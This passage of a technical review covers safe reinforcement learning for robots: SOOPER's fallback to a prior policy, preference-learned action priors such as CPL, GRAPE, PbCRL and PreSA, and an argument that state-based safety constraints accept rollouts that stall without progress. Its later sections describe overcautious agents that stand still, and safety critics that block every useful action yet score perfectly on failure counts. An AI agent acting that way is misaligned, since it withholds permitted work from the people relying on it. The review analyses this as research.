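For example, suppose a robot may spend at most 10 undiscounted seconds in a hazardous area. It has spent 4 seconds there, and its next action would take 1 more. The prior policy would then need 3 seconds to get out, and the allowance for uncertainty adds 1. The total is 9, so the robot goes ahead. One second later it proposes going deeper, to a place 4 seconds from the exit. The total is now 5 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 11, so the prior policy takes over instead. It takes about 3 seconds to leave, as the previous check had allowed for, and the robot finishes with about 8 seconds in the area.

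### Learning to outperform the prior policy

The agent does most of its learning in the model, where it can try actions that would be unacceptable in reality. Each simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would have received from there.

Suppose the prior policy would earn 4 from some state. A simulated episode that triggers the switch there ends with a reward of 4. If the agent finds a way to continue that passes every check and earns 6, it learns to do that instead. If everything it finds earns 3, triggering the switch remains the better choice. This final reward therefore encourages the agent to avoid the prior policy exactly where it can safely do better. Some earlier methods used a fixed penalty for triggering the switch, which has to be tuned by hand and could make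 the agent avoid the prior policy even where that policy is best.

SOOPER builds the safety condition into how episodes end, so it can use an ordinary learning algorithm without a multiplier. In experiments with these endings, the agent called on the prior policy less and less as training went on. When the endings were removed, the agent got no signal that it had triggered the switch, and it still ran up high costs in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car.

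Pessimism can also prevent the agent from collecting the data it needs. In the crossing, suppose the prior policy always waits, the budget is 0.05 and the model's uncertainty adds 0.04 to the detour's true risk of 0.02. The total of 0.06 exceeds the budget, so the agent waits and never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty. SOOPER adds a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, so that the agent explores as far as the check allows. This helps only if those places provide information about the detour.

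SOOPER's predecessor, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), also explores where it is uncertain, but it ignores the task's reward for a set number of episodes while it expands the set of policies known to be safe. Its performance guarantee covers only what comes after that phase. SOOPER adds the uncertainty bonus to the task's reward, so it explores and optimises for the task from the start.

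### The two guarantees

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is at most $d$ in every episode of training. The proof follows the robot's example. Each check that passes shows that the agent could take the action, retreat and remain within budget. When a check fails, the agent makes the retreat that the previous check allowed for, and if the very first check fails, the prior policy runs from the start. The theorem requires that:

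- the next state is a fixed function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise;
- that function, the reward and the cost all change smoothly, with known limits on how fast;
- the function belongs to a class in which data about one state and action are informative about similar ones, with a known bound on its complexity;
- the true function always lies within the model's stated uncertainty, except with probability $\delta$;
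- the prior policy stays within budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and from any state its expected cost is no higher than the optimal policy's.

The last condition is hard to meet because "any state" includes states that only the exploring agent would visit. The proof also requires a large uncertainty weight. For a system with seven state variables and a discount factor of 0.99, the weight is about 360 times the maximum cost, times a further factor for the confidence level and the noise. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues tuned the weight as a hyperparameter. They found the neural network ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable, but there is no proof that such estimates are correct.

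The second theorem concerns regret, the total return lost during training compared with the best policy the budget allows. Over $N$ episodes,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\bar\pi_n)\big) \le \mathcal{O}\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\big)$$

where $\bar\pi_n$ is the agent's policy with the switch included. $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the environment, and it grows with $N$. If it grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, the average loss per episode goes to zero. A method can't meet this standard by staying safe and learning nothing, since an agent that used a mediocre prior policy forever would lose the same amount in every episode.

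The crossing doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it has three separate choices. SOOPER checks each action as it comes up, so it would settle on the detour here, as a veto does, and do slightly worse than the best mixture of bridge and detour.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with five runs of each. They trained the prior policy in a version of the environment with different physics, such as a car model that ignored how the tyres grip the ground, then continued training in the correct version. Of the methods they compared, only SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget throughout training in all five tasks. Its final performance matched or beat every other method that stayed within budget. The experiments measured undiscounted cost, which is a stricter test than the discounted cost in the theorem.

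Several variations show which parts of SOOPER do the work:

- *A simpler fallback.* When the goal in a navigation task shrank from a radius of 0.3 to 0.15, a version that braked in place of following the prior policy stayed safe but learned more slowly. Agents whose task policy started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even when the prior policy was available as a fallback.
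- *A different learner.* With the same switch but an ordinary constrained learning algorithm, the agent was still safe, but it learned more slowly and ended with lower returns in every task.
- *Other prior policies.* Three prior policies of differing caution all led to near-optimal performance within the budget.
- *Disturbances.* SOOPER stayed within budget when random disturbances of up to 0.25 affected actions that range from −1 to 1, although this noise breaks the theorem's first condition.

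The physical test used a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of a collision rises with the car's speed. In five runs starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and kept the average cost within the budget throughout. In a second test, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the budget.

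The car could touch a tyre and still stay within the budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, used the same setup with a budget of 15, chosen to allow minor contact but not hard collisions. That is a sensible limit for a toy car and a stack of tyres.

Vignola and colleagues also criticise SOOPER, arguing that adding uncertainty to the cost can make an agent far too cautious and that the exploration bonus needs careful tuning. Their method, SBSRL, samples several plausible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if it stays within budget in all of them. Instead of using a bonus, it requires each policy to visit a minimum amount of uncertainty. This requirement has no effect when the policy with the highest predicted reward is already informative enough.

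In five simulated tasks with 25 runs each, SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER. It used only five neural networks as its plausible models, and its safety theorem doesn't cover that version. On the race car, over 75 episodes and three runs, it improved on its starting policy and stayed within budget, but it was compared there with a version of itself that averaged the models' predictions, not with SOOPER.

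## Action priors learned from preferences

An action prior trained to imitate recorded behaviour also reproduces the earlier agents' mistakes, but human judgements can correct for this. A person watches two short segments of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one, which is usually easier than writing a reward function or demonstrating the task well. From many such choices, an algorithm can learn which actions the person prefers in which states, and later exploration can start from a policy that favours those actions.

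### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items from pairwise comparisons. It gives each segment $\sigma$ a utility $u(\sigma)$ and predicts the judge's choice from the difference:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{u(\sigma_1)}}{e^{u(\sigma_1)} + e^{u(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(\sigma_1) - u(\sigma_2))}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is better than, according to the judge". If two options have equal utilities, the judge prefers each with probability 0.5. The probability of preferring the option with higher utility is 0.73 when the utilities differ by 1 and 0.95 when they differ by 3. Multiplying every utility by the same large number therefore makes the modelled judge more consistent. Learning means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable.

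The usual utility is the sum of the rewards in the segment. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, point out a problem with this when the only reward comes at the goal. Two segments that both stop short of the goal have the same sum, even if the robot approached the goal in one and moved away in the other. They use regret instead, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available:

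$$u(\sigma) = -\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

The stars refer to the policy that is best by the judge's own standards. In the crossing, suppose the judge values reaching the goal at 1 and a fall at −1. The bridge is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the detour 0.9 × (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.864, and waiting 0. One segment shows only the first step of the detour, and another shows the agent waiting. Neither contains any reward, so based on summed reward, the judge would pick each with probability 0.5. The regret is 0 for the first and 0.864 for the second, so based on regret, the judge would pick the detour with probability 0.70.

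Regret also excludes the effect of luck. A run that crosses the bridge safely earns 1 and a successful detour earns 0.9, but the bridge's regret is 0.064 higher. Real judges may well prefer the lucky crossing, and a policy trained on their choices would then learn to take the bridge.

### From regret to a policy

The standard way to use such comparisons is to learn a reward function first and then run reinforcement learning on it. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) needs neither step. It relies on the prior-weighted update from the previous section. In terms of the state's value $V^*$, that update is

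$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

The left side is the negative regret of one action, and the right side contains only action probabilities. A segment's utility is therefore a score that any policy network can calculate:

$$S_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

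Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss, where $\sigma^+$ is the segment the judge chose and $\sigma^-$ the one the judge rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_\theta(\sigma^+) - S_\theta(\sigma^-))}}\right]$$

Minimising the loss makes the actions in chosen segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. Hejna and colleagues' main version omits $\pi_0$, which is equivalent to using a uniform prior.

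With unlimited comparisons from the judge above and $\beta = 0.1$, the learned policy takes the bridge 35% of the time and the detour 65%, and almost never waits. Its risk is 0.048, compared with 0.064 in the previous section's table, where the agent had the same uniform prior and temperature but no penalty for falls. Nobody sets a risk budget, so the risk depends on how much the judge dislikes falls.

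With limited data, the loss doesn't fully determine the policy. The loss stays the same if training lowers the scores of both segments equally and moves that probability to an action in neither, which could be dangerous. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's score by a number below 1, so that the loss falls when the policy keeps to actions in the data. They also first train the policy to imitate all the segments, which helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

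Experiments tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks when it received the robot's exact state, and roughly matched its main competing method when it received images. It trained 1.6 times as fast as that method, with less than a quarter of the parameters. However, a fully trained agent judged the comparisons by estimated regret, so the data fitted CPL's assumption by construction. With 100 to 500 real human judgements, the results were mixed. CPL scored 109 on one set of hopping-robot data, against 87 and 89 for two alternatives, but 48 on a set of walking-robot data, against 72 and 77. The walking-robot judgements apparently came from a single person following preset rules. None of these tests measured safety.

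### GRAPE

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies nearly the same loss to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate successful demonstrations. This model serves as $\pi_0$, and each comparison is between two whole rollouts from the same starting state.

Human labels for long robot rollouts are expensive, so GRAPE produces its preferences automatically:

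1. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and picks out key points in the scene, such as positions on the objects.
2. A language model writes a cost function for each stage, based on those points and on the designer's objective.
3. Each rollout $\zeta$ gets a score that combines its likelihood under the current policy, its stage costs $C_i$ and whether it succeeded:

$$R(\zeta) = \lambda_1 \log \pi(\zeta) + \lambda_2\, e^{-\sum_i C_i} + \lambda_3\, I_{\text{success}}(\zeta)$$

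4. The algorithm pairs the highest-scoring rollouts with the lowest-scoring ones, trains on these pairs, collects new rollouts and repeats.

The designer sets the objective by adjusting thresholds in the cost functions. Lowering the threshold for collision costs favours safety, and lowering the threshold for path costs favours efficiency. The table shows the collision rate in per cent, with the success rate in brackets.

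| Version | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3 (34.6) | 66.5 (27.5) |
| Task completion | 38.6 (58.5) | 59.5 (42.5) |
| Efficiency | 58.5 (51.7) | 57.5 (38.5) |
| Safety | 29.8 (54.3) | 46.0 (37.0) |

The headline 37% reduction in collisions is the average of a 44% reduction on the real robot and a 31% reduction in simulation. Part of the reduction probably comes from the model being better at the task, because the task-completion version also collided less than the imitation-trained model. The efficiency version took the fewest steps but collided more often on the real robot than the model it started from, even though its success rate was 17 percentage points higher. The safety version still had a collision rate of about 30%.

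In a separate set of 300 real-robot trials covering 30 tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, against 32.3% for imitation alone and 39.3% for a version that compared single steps instead of whole rollouts. The success term in the score was the most important of the three. Without it, average success in simulation fell from 43.1% to 34.4%.

### Exploring from a preferred policy

CPL and GRAPE have no budget and don't block actions, so they aren't safety constraints, and their designers didn't intend them to be. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists "preference-aligned action priors" beside safety critics and constrained policy optimisation as a way to confine exploration to safe regions.

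A preference-trained policy can act as a prior in two ways. If reinforcement learning only starts from it, the first trials resemble behaviour the judges liked, but later updates can move the policy far away from it. If it also serves as $\pi_0$ in the penalised objective from the previous section, the penalty pulls the policy towards it throughout training.

As with other priors, this pull does not limit risk. Suppose an agent in the crossing uses the policy with a risk of 0.048 as its prior, then learns from a reward for reaching the goal, with no penalty for falls. At a temperature of 0.1, it learns to take the bridge 39% of the time, which raises its risk to 0.051, just over a budget of 0.05.

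### Learning the cost from comparisons

Engineers can also use comparisons to learn the constraint itself. A passenger may be unable to define uncomfortable driving but still know which of two drives was less comfortable. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from labels marking which of two rollouts is safer and whether each one is acceptable. They shift the learned cost so that the limit is zero, then train a policy with a Lagrange multiplier.

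The Bradley–Terry model learns to rank rollouts, so it can order them all correctly and still misjudge whether a policy satisfies a CMDP's limit on average cost. Suppose four rollouts have true costs of 5, 10, 15 and 90, and the limit is 20. The average is 30, so the policy breaks the constraint. If learned costs below zero count as safe, a model that gives the rollouts costs of −1, −0.6, −0.4 and 1.5 ranks and classifies all four correctly. But the average learned cost is −0.125, so the policy appears safe. Such errors are likely because accidents tend to cause further accidents, which gives a few rollouts very high costs.

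The method, PbCRL, changes the loss for rollouts labelled unsafe. Instead of pushing their learned cost $\hat C$ above zero, it pushes it above a margin $\delta$:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat C(\tau) - \delta)}}$$

If a margin of 1 raises the last rollout's learned cost from 1.5 to 2.5, the average becomes 0.125, which reveals the violation. Another loss term rewards variation in the learned costs, which gives the policy a clearer signal. While the policy trains, people label small batches of new rollouts, and the algorithm adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe rollouts matches the labelled share.

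The table gives the true cost per episode, with the return in brackets. RLSF, an earlier method, learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each state.

| Task | Cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |
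| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.8 (2,619) | 4.7 (2,367) | 5.6 (2,494) | 3.3 (2,084) |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.9 (3,057) | 4.6 (2,659) | 4.9 (2,807) | 3.7 (2,415) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.0 (5,876) | 4.9 (5,247) | 5.9 (5,948) | 4.1 (4,816) |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit in all six tasks. The plain model exceeded the limit in every task except Walker2d, where it earned more reward than PbCRL. RLSF was the safest in every task but nearly useless in the three navigation tasks, which Li and colleagues attribute to overestimated costs.

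A simpler remedy would be to train the plain model against a stricter limit. Li and colleagues found that this lowered the cost but gave a worse trade-off with reward, and they object that it needs tuning for each task. Their own margin needs some tuning too, since 0.1 was too small in their tests and 2 made the agent overly cautious. The method also assumes the labels contain no mistakes.

### Separate labels for preference and safety

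Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, don't learn a cost function at all. Their method, PreSA, uses two kinds of label on recorded segments: which of two did the task better, and whether each was safe. The first kind goes into CPL's loss. For the second, PreSA compares each segment's score $S_\theta(\sigma)$ with the average score $z$ and treats the result as a prediction of the safety label $y$, which is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe:

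$$p(y \mid \sigma) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-y\,(S_\theta(\sigma) - z)}}$$

The prediction is right when the policy, relative to the reference policy, has made safe segments more likely than average and unsafe ones less likely. PreSA minimises the preference loss under the constraint that the average of $p$ is at least a threshold, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to balance the loss and the constraint.

Unlike a limit on cost, this condition averages over recorded segments, so a policy can satisfy it while still favouring a few unsafe ones. Gong and colleagues prove that a policy which meets the condition on a large dataset will also roughly meet it on new segments, and conclude that it will remain safe when deployed. But the proof covers only new segments from the same source as the old ones, and the learned policy may visit quite different states.

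PreSA was tested on 38 simulated tasks with artificial labels, using 10,000 pairs of segments per dataset. The table gives the average cost in three groups of tasks, scaled so that anything up to 1 is safe, with the scaled reward in brackets. The "single label" method marks a segment as good only if it is both safe and the better of its pair.

| Tasks | Single label | Learned reward and cost | PreSA | Imitating safe rollouts |
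|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 0.82 (0.10) | 1.50 (0.24) | 0.78 (0.22) | 0.63 (0.27) |
| Bullet Gym | 1.70 (0.06) | 1.71 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.28) | 0.86 (0.41) |
| Driving | 0.22 (0.00) | 1.28 (0.39) | 0.44 (0.27) | 1.20 (0.20) |

PreSA was the only method whose average cost stayed within the limit in all three groups, although it exceeded the limit in some individual tasks, including two of the four button-pressing ones. Given the true costs, simple imitation of safe rollouts (last column) met the limit in the first two groups and earned more reward than PreSA. PreSA is therefore most useful when nobody has recorded the true costs.

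Gong and colleagues also collected real human feedback on simulated driving through an intersection and around a U-turn. Evaluators rated 85% of PreSA's drives as safe, compared with 77% for CPL trained on a single overall preference. This is limited evidence for asking the two questions separately, since it comes from ten drives per method across three random seeds.

### Safety that many judges share

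Often nobody has collected separate safety labels. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, start instead from the ordinary preferences of people with different goals. Whatever these people agree on is a candidate safety rule. For example, one person may want a robot to run fast and another may want it to stand still, but neither wants it to hit a wall.

One approach is to learn a single reward function from everyone's choices and add it to the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown show that this function can also absorb the goals of the majority. In their tests, the combined reward worked less well on new tasks when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. It was also sensitive to how the two rewards were weighted.

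Their method instead learns a set of skills. A network sorts the preferences into groups, without labels showing who gave them, and represents each group by a short code $z$. A low-level policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ then learns to behave in line with each group's preferences. For a new task, the low-level policy is frozen, and a high-level policy learns only which code to use at each step, from a reward that does not account for safety.

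Of these methods, this is the clearest case of an action prior that confines exploration. SPiRL and Parrot restrict learning in a similar way, but they take their skills from recordings, so the skills can be unsafe. Lin and Brown also keep each component of the code within three standard deviations of its average. In the earlier Parrot example, this limit would cap the robot's speed near the stairs at 0.6 metres per second.

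In six simulated environments, safety costs were scaled so that an agent that learned only from the task reward had a cost of 1.00. The skill-based agents averaged 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the version, and earned 92% to 93% of the reward of a method that knew the true safety costs. They did worst in an environment with randomly placed hazards, where the cost was 0.07 for one version and 0.17 for the other. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preference labels at random, safety got worse but task performance barely changed, so an operator who monitored only task performance would not notice the problem.

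### Judging whole segments

A judge who makes one overall choice weighs safety against everything else in the segment. Lin and Brown work out when safety always wins. If a segment has $L$ steps and each step is worth at most $r_{\max}$ to the judge, in either direction, then every safe segment beats every unsafe one if the penalty for a violation satisfies

$$K > 2 L\, r_{\max}$$

For a segment of 64 steps worth up to 1 each, the penalty for a single violation must exceed 128. With a smaller penalty, a judge may sometimes prefer an unsafe segment because the robot did the task well. But a penalty this large also makes the judge rank a robot that stands still for the whole segment above one that finishes the job and scrapes a wall. The single-label method in Gong and colleagues' tests had a similar problem. It often rewarded segments that were safe but only slightly better than a poor alternative,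 and its policies achieved almost nothing.

Asking people for the reason behind a preference helps to separate unsafe behaviour from behaviour that is merely worse. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had people compare segments from a learned simulator of a car-racing game and say whether each was safe. In one suggested setting, the label is 1 if the judge rejected the other segment as unsafe, and 0.75 if the judge merely thought the chosen one was better, for instance because it got closer to the goal. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a utility difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. No finite difference fits a label of 1 exactly, so training keeps lowering the unsafe segment's utility relative to the chosen one's. In tests with real users, training with these reasons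 could make driving significantly safer in the respects that users named, but it sometimes worsened performance or other kinds of safety.

A segment can also end before its actions cause harm. If a segment stops when the robot rolling towards the stairs is 20 centimetres from the edge and can no longer brake in time, a label based on costs within the segment would still be "safe", because the robot hasn't fallen yet. Regret would include the coming fall, because $Q^*$ covers everything that follows an action, but labelling by regret works only if the judge can see that the fall is unavoidable.

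The same property means that a comparison can reflect progress. Suppose a robot starts six steps from its goal in two five-step segments, walking towards the goal in the first and standing still in the second. Both segments are safe and neither reaches the goal, so the total reward is zero in both, as is any cost that marks only unsafe states. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.9, the first segment has no regret and the second has a regret of 0.24, the value lost by starting five steps late. A fairly consistent judge, with utilities multiplied by ten, picks the first 92% of the time. PreSA's safety labels are the same for both segments, so only its other question, about which segment did the task better, distinguishes them.

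That information reaches the robot only through training. The finished policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and nobody compares segments while it runs. If the robot gets into an unfamiliar position and starts moving back and forth, the policy can keep choosing the same two actions indefinitely.

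## Why a state constraint accepts a rollout that makes no progress

A robot that moves back and forth in a safe area breaks no safety constraint. Deng and colleagues accept that safety critics, constrained policy optimisation and preference-aligned action priors curb unsafe behaviour. But they argue that none of these methods can detect rollouts that "remain feasible yet make no progress", because the constraints concern the safety of states.

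The complaint comes from training real robot arms, where a human operator takes over when the policy goes wrong. Deng and colleagues argue that most of the operator's effort goes into rollouts that are harmless but make no progress. With an earlier training method, operators controlled the arm for 34.3% of all steps, averaged over five tasks such as folding a towel. That figure doesn't separate stalls from danger, so it shows how much operators intervened but not that stalls caused most of the interventions.

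### The argument step by step

The case against state constraints, as critics and CMDPs normally use them, has five steps:

1. The cost of a step depends only on the current state and action. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, list this among the limitations of the CMDP.
2. The designer gives unsafe states and actions a positive cost and everything else a cost of zero.
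3. A stalled rollout contains only safe states and actions.
4. Its total cost is therefore zero, however long it lasts and whatever the discount.
5. A safety critic learns to predict this total, or the probability of failure, so an accurate critic gives every action in the stalled rollout an estimate of zero.

More data can't fix this, because zero is the correct estimate of a stalled rollout's cost. Giving the policy a memory of past costs, as Canary and Simmer do, doesn't help either, because a stalled rollout has no past costs. Over a run of stalled rollouts, a Lagrange multiplier falls to zero because the agent is under budget, and then only the reward can get the agent moving.

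The table applies several of the tests from earlier sections to the crossing, with a budget or threshold of 0.05.

| Test | Wait | Detour | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost within the budget | passes | passes | fails |
| SQRL's veto, with an accurate undiscounted critic | passes | passes | fails |
| CSC's threshold after a round without failures (0.0005) | passes | fails | fails |
| SOOPER's check, if model uncertainty adds 0.04 to the detour's risk | passes | fails | fails |
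| Remaining budget never negative in any run | passes | fails | fails |

Stricter tests eliminate the detour, which is the sensible choice, and leave waiting untouched.

Definitions of feasibility also don't require progress. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which the policy keeps satisfying the constraints. For a robot that starts at rest on a flat floor, a policy that never moves has the largest possible feasible set, because the set contains every safe starting position. The method also maximises return, so it relies on the reward to rule out this policy.

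### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to prove parallel programs correct. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In its first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. This holds even if one of them never gets a turn, but a proof of liveness has to exclude that possibility.

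Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property $P$ as the set of executions that satisfy it. For a safety property, every execution that violates $P$ contains a point after which nothing can put it right:

$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists i \;\; \forall \beta: \;\; \sigma_i \beta \notin P$$

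Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the execution $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is any continuation. For a liveness property, every finite beginning $\alpha$ has some continuation that satisfies $P$:

$$\forall \alpha \;\; \exists \beta: \;\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"Never fall into the pit" is a safety property, since a record that ends in the pit proves a violation. "Eventually reach the goal" is a liveness property, since no finite record of waiting proves that the agent will never set off. If the agent beside the pit can reconsider after each step, it may wait for a million steps and still set off on the next one.

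Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) writes out both parts for an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid containing bombs:

$$G(\neg \text{bomb}) \wedge F(\text{goal})$$

$G$ means "at every step" and $F$ means "at some step". A state constraint covers only the $G$ part. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes safe reinforcement learning in general as concerned with safety properties.

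The match isn't exact for every constraint in this field. Waiting also satisfies a limit on average cost, but such a limit is a property of a whole collection of runs, not of a single execution. For example, whether a policy takes the bridge in at most three runs out of eight depends on all eight runs.

Some ways of getting stuck do count as safety violations. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because a program reaches deadlock at an identifiable moment. Pushing the box into a corner in Leike and colleagues' grid also happens at an identifiable moment, and a constraint on the box's position can forbid it. An agent that moves back and forth has no identifiable moment at which it becomes stuck. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) reports that neural networks steering many agents through a crowded map often make an agent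 alternate between two positions. Both positions are harmless, so the method has to compare an agent's location with its location a few steps earlier. If an agent that hasn't reached its goal returns to a recent location, a simple default rule takes over from the network.

### What a monitor can enforce

A veto on single actions is a kind of monitor. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proves that monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties, because they have to decide from the steps so far, without knowing what the program would do next. The result is materially the same if the monitor replaces a forbidden step with an acceptable one instead of stopping the program.

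Forbidding more executions can never violate a safety property, so a monitor that is much too strict still enforces the original rule, even if it permits nothing. Schneider warns that excessive strictness can have serious drawbacks, but checking compliance with the rule does not reveal them. Similarly, a safety critic that blocks every useful action gets a perfect score if an engineer evaluates it only by counting failures.

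*Enforcing Non-Safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* shows that monitors able to do more than stop the program can also enforce some liveness properties. In a robot, that would require a fallback that can make progress on the task. Recovery RL's recovery policy does not provide this, because it learns only to reduce risk. SOOPER's prior policy may make progress, though perhaps slowly.

### Doesn't the reward prevent stalling?

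In the crossing example, the CMDP's objective favours reaching the goal over waiting, because waiting earns no reward. But the agent has to reach the goal at least once to learn that reaching it earns more.

Suppose a robot gets a reward only after making 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. Choosing at random, it succeeds about once in a million rollouts. Until then, a rollout that gets 19 choices right earns the same as one that stalls at the start. The robot experiences falls much sooner. If moving around leads to a fall in 10% of rollouts and standing still never does, the penalised objective is $-0.1\lambda$ for moving and 0 for standing still. With a budget of 0.05, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises until the robot stands still in about half of its rollouts, which doubles the expected wait for the first success. A fixed penalty would keep discouraging movement until the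 robot hardly moved, much like Mani and colleagues' agent, which ended up moving back and forth between a few cells of its island.

Even after the first successes, the signal can be weak. With a discount of 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal has a value of 0.366, and wasting one step lowers this by only 0.0037. An error of that size would be normal in a learned critic. Deng and colleagues add that a single camera frame gives little information about where an action will lead.

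Designers can make the reward more frequent. Leike and colleagues' grids deduct a point for every step, so long stalls lower the total reward from the first episode onwards. However, the deduction is the same whether the agent moves towards the goal or stays on the spot, so it doesn't identify which steps were wasted. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses hindsight relabelling, which treats a place the agent reached as if it had been the goal. This turns many failed attempts into useful examples, but the agent can learn only how to stay at the start from a rollout that stalls there.

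The reward also changes behaviour only through policy updates. If the algorithm updates the policy between rollouts, a robot that starts to alternate between two positions will typically continue until the time limit. After training, the updates stop, so low reward has no effect on the robot.

### Deadlines and preferences

A deadline makes lack of progress checkable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody should be denied a resource forever. The rule is not a safety property, because access could always come later. Adding a maximum waiting time makes it one, because a record of somebody waiting longer than that proves a violation. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) argues more generally that a requirement for something good to happen within a certain time has many characteristics of safety.

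A constraint can rule out a stall if designers put a clock in the state and assign a cost to being late. Step 2 of the argument describes only how they usually assign costs. But a deadline at the end of the task detects a stall late. Rollouts in Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' experiments end after 500 steps, so if a robot stalled at step 20, a constraint on finishing in time would not be violated until about 480 steps later. A tighter deadline can make the agent less safe. In the crossing, a deadline of one step rules out the detour and leaves the bridge as the only way to reach the goal in time.

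Deng and colleagues' description also fits preference-trained policies less well than it fits the other two families. Comparisons between whole segments can reflect progress, as in CPL and GRAPE, so the training signal isn't limited to the safety of states. But the comparisons stop when training ends, so they can't detect a stall as it happens.

Low and Kumar also train on segments, but with safety labels. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward, learns to predict whether a segment is safe, and the policy receives the same summary. A person could in principle label a long stretch of dithering as unsafe, but Low and Kumar define a whole rollout as unsafe if any segment of it is. That is sensible for a collision, which later good behaviour can't undo. If dithering were labelled unsafe, though, a rollout in which the robot hesitated for a while and then finished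 the job would also count as unsafe.

### When waiting is right

A delivery robot should sometimes wait, for example until a person walking through a doorway has passed. Stopping was also the sensible response when SafeVLA faced practically impossible tasks.

A rollout that is going well can also briefly appear to make poor progress. Deng and colleagues point out that a robot arm often passes through unpromising states while it makes contact with an object, aligns a part or adjusts its grip, and that none of these requires intervention. Their detector, described in the next section, therefore looks for a lasting lack of progress.

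A constraint that banned standing still would be wrong, because stopping for ten seconds can be appropriate at a busy doorway even though it can be a fault at an empty one. To distinguish the two cases, the robot needs an estimate of what it could achieve by moving, which a cost function for unsafe states doesn't provide.

### Stalls caused by caution

Everything so far shows that safety constraints permit stalls. There is also evidence that they can cause them, although it comes from simulations.

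Srinivasan and colleagues report that when SQRL had to fall back on the least risky action, that action typically stabilised the robot and avoided a fall, but limited the reward it could collect for the rest of the episode. They give no count of how often this happened.

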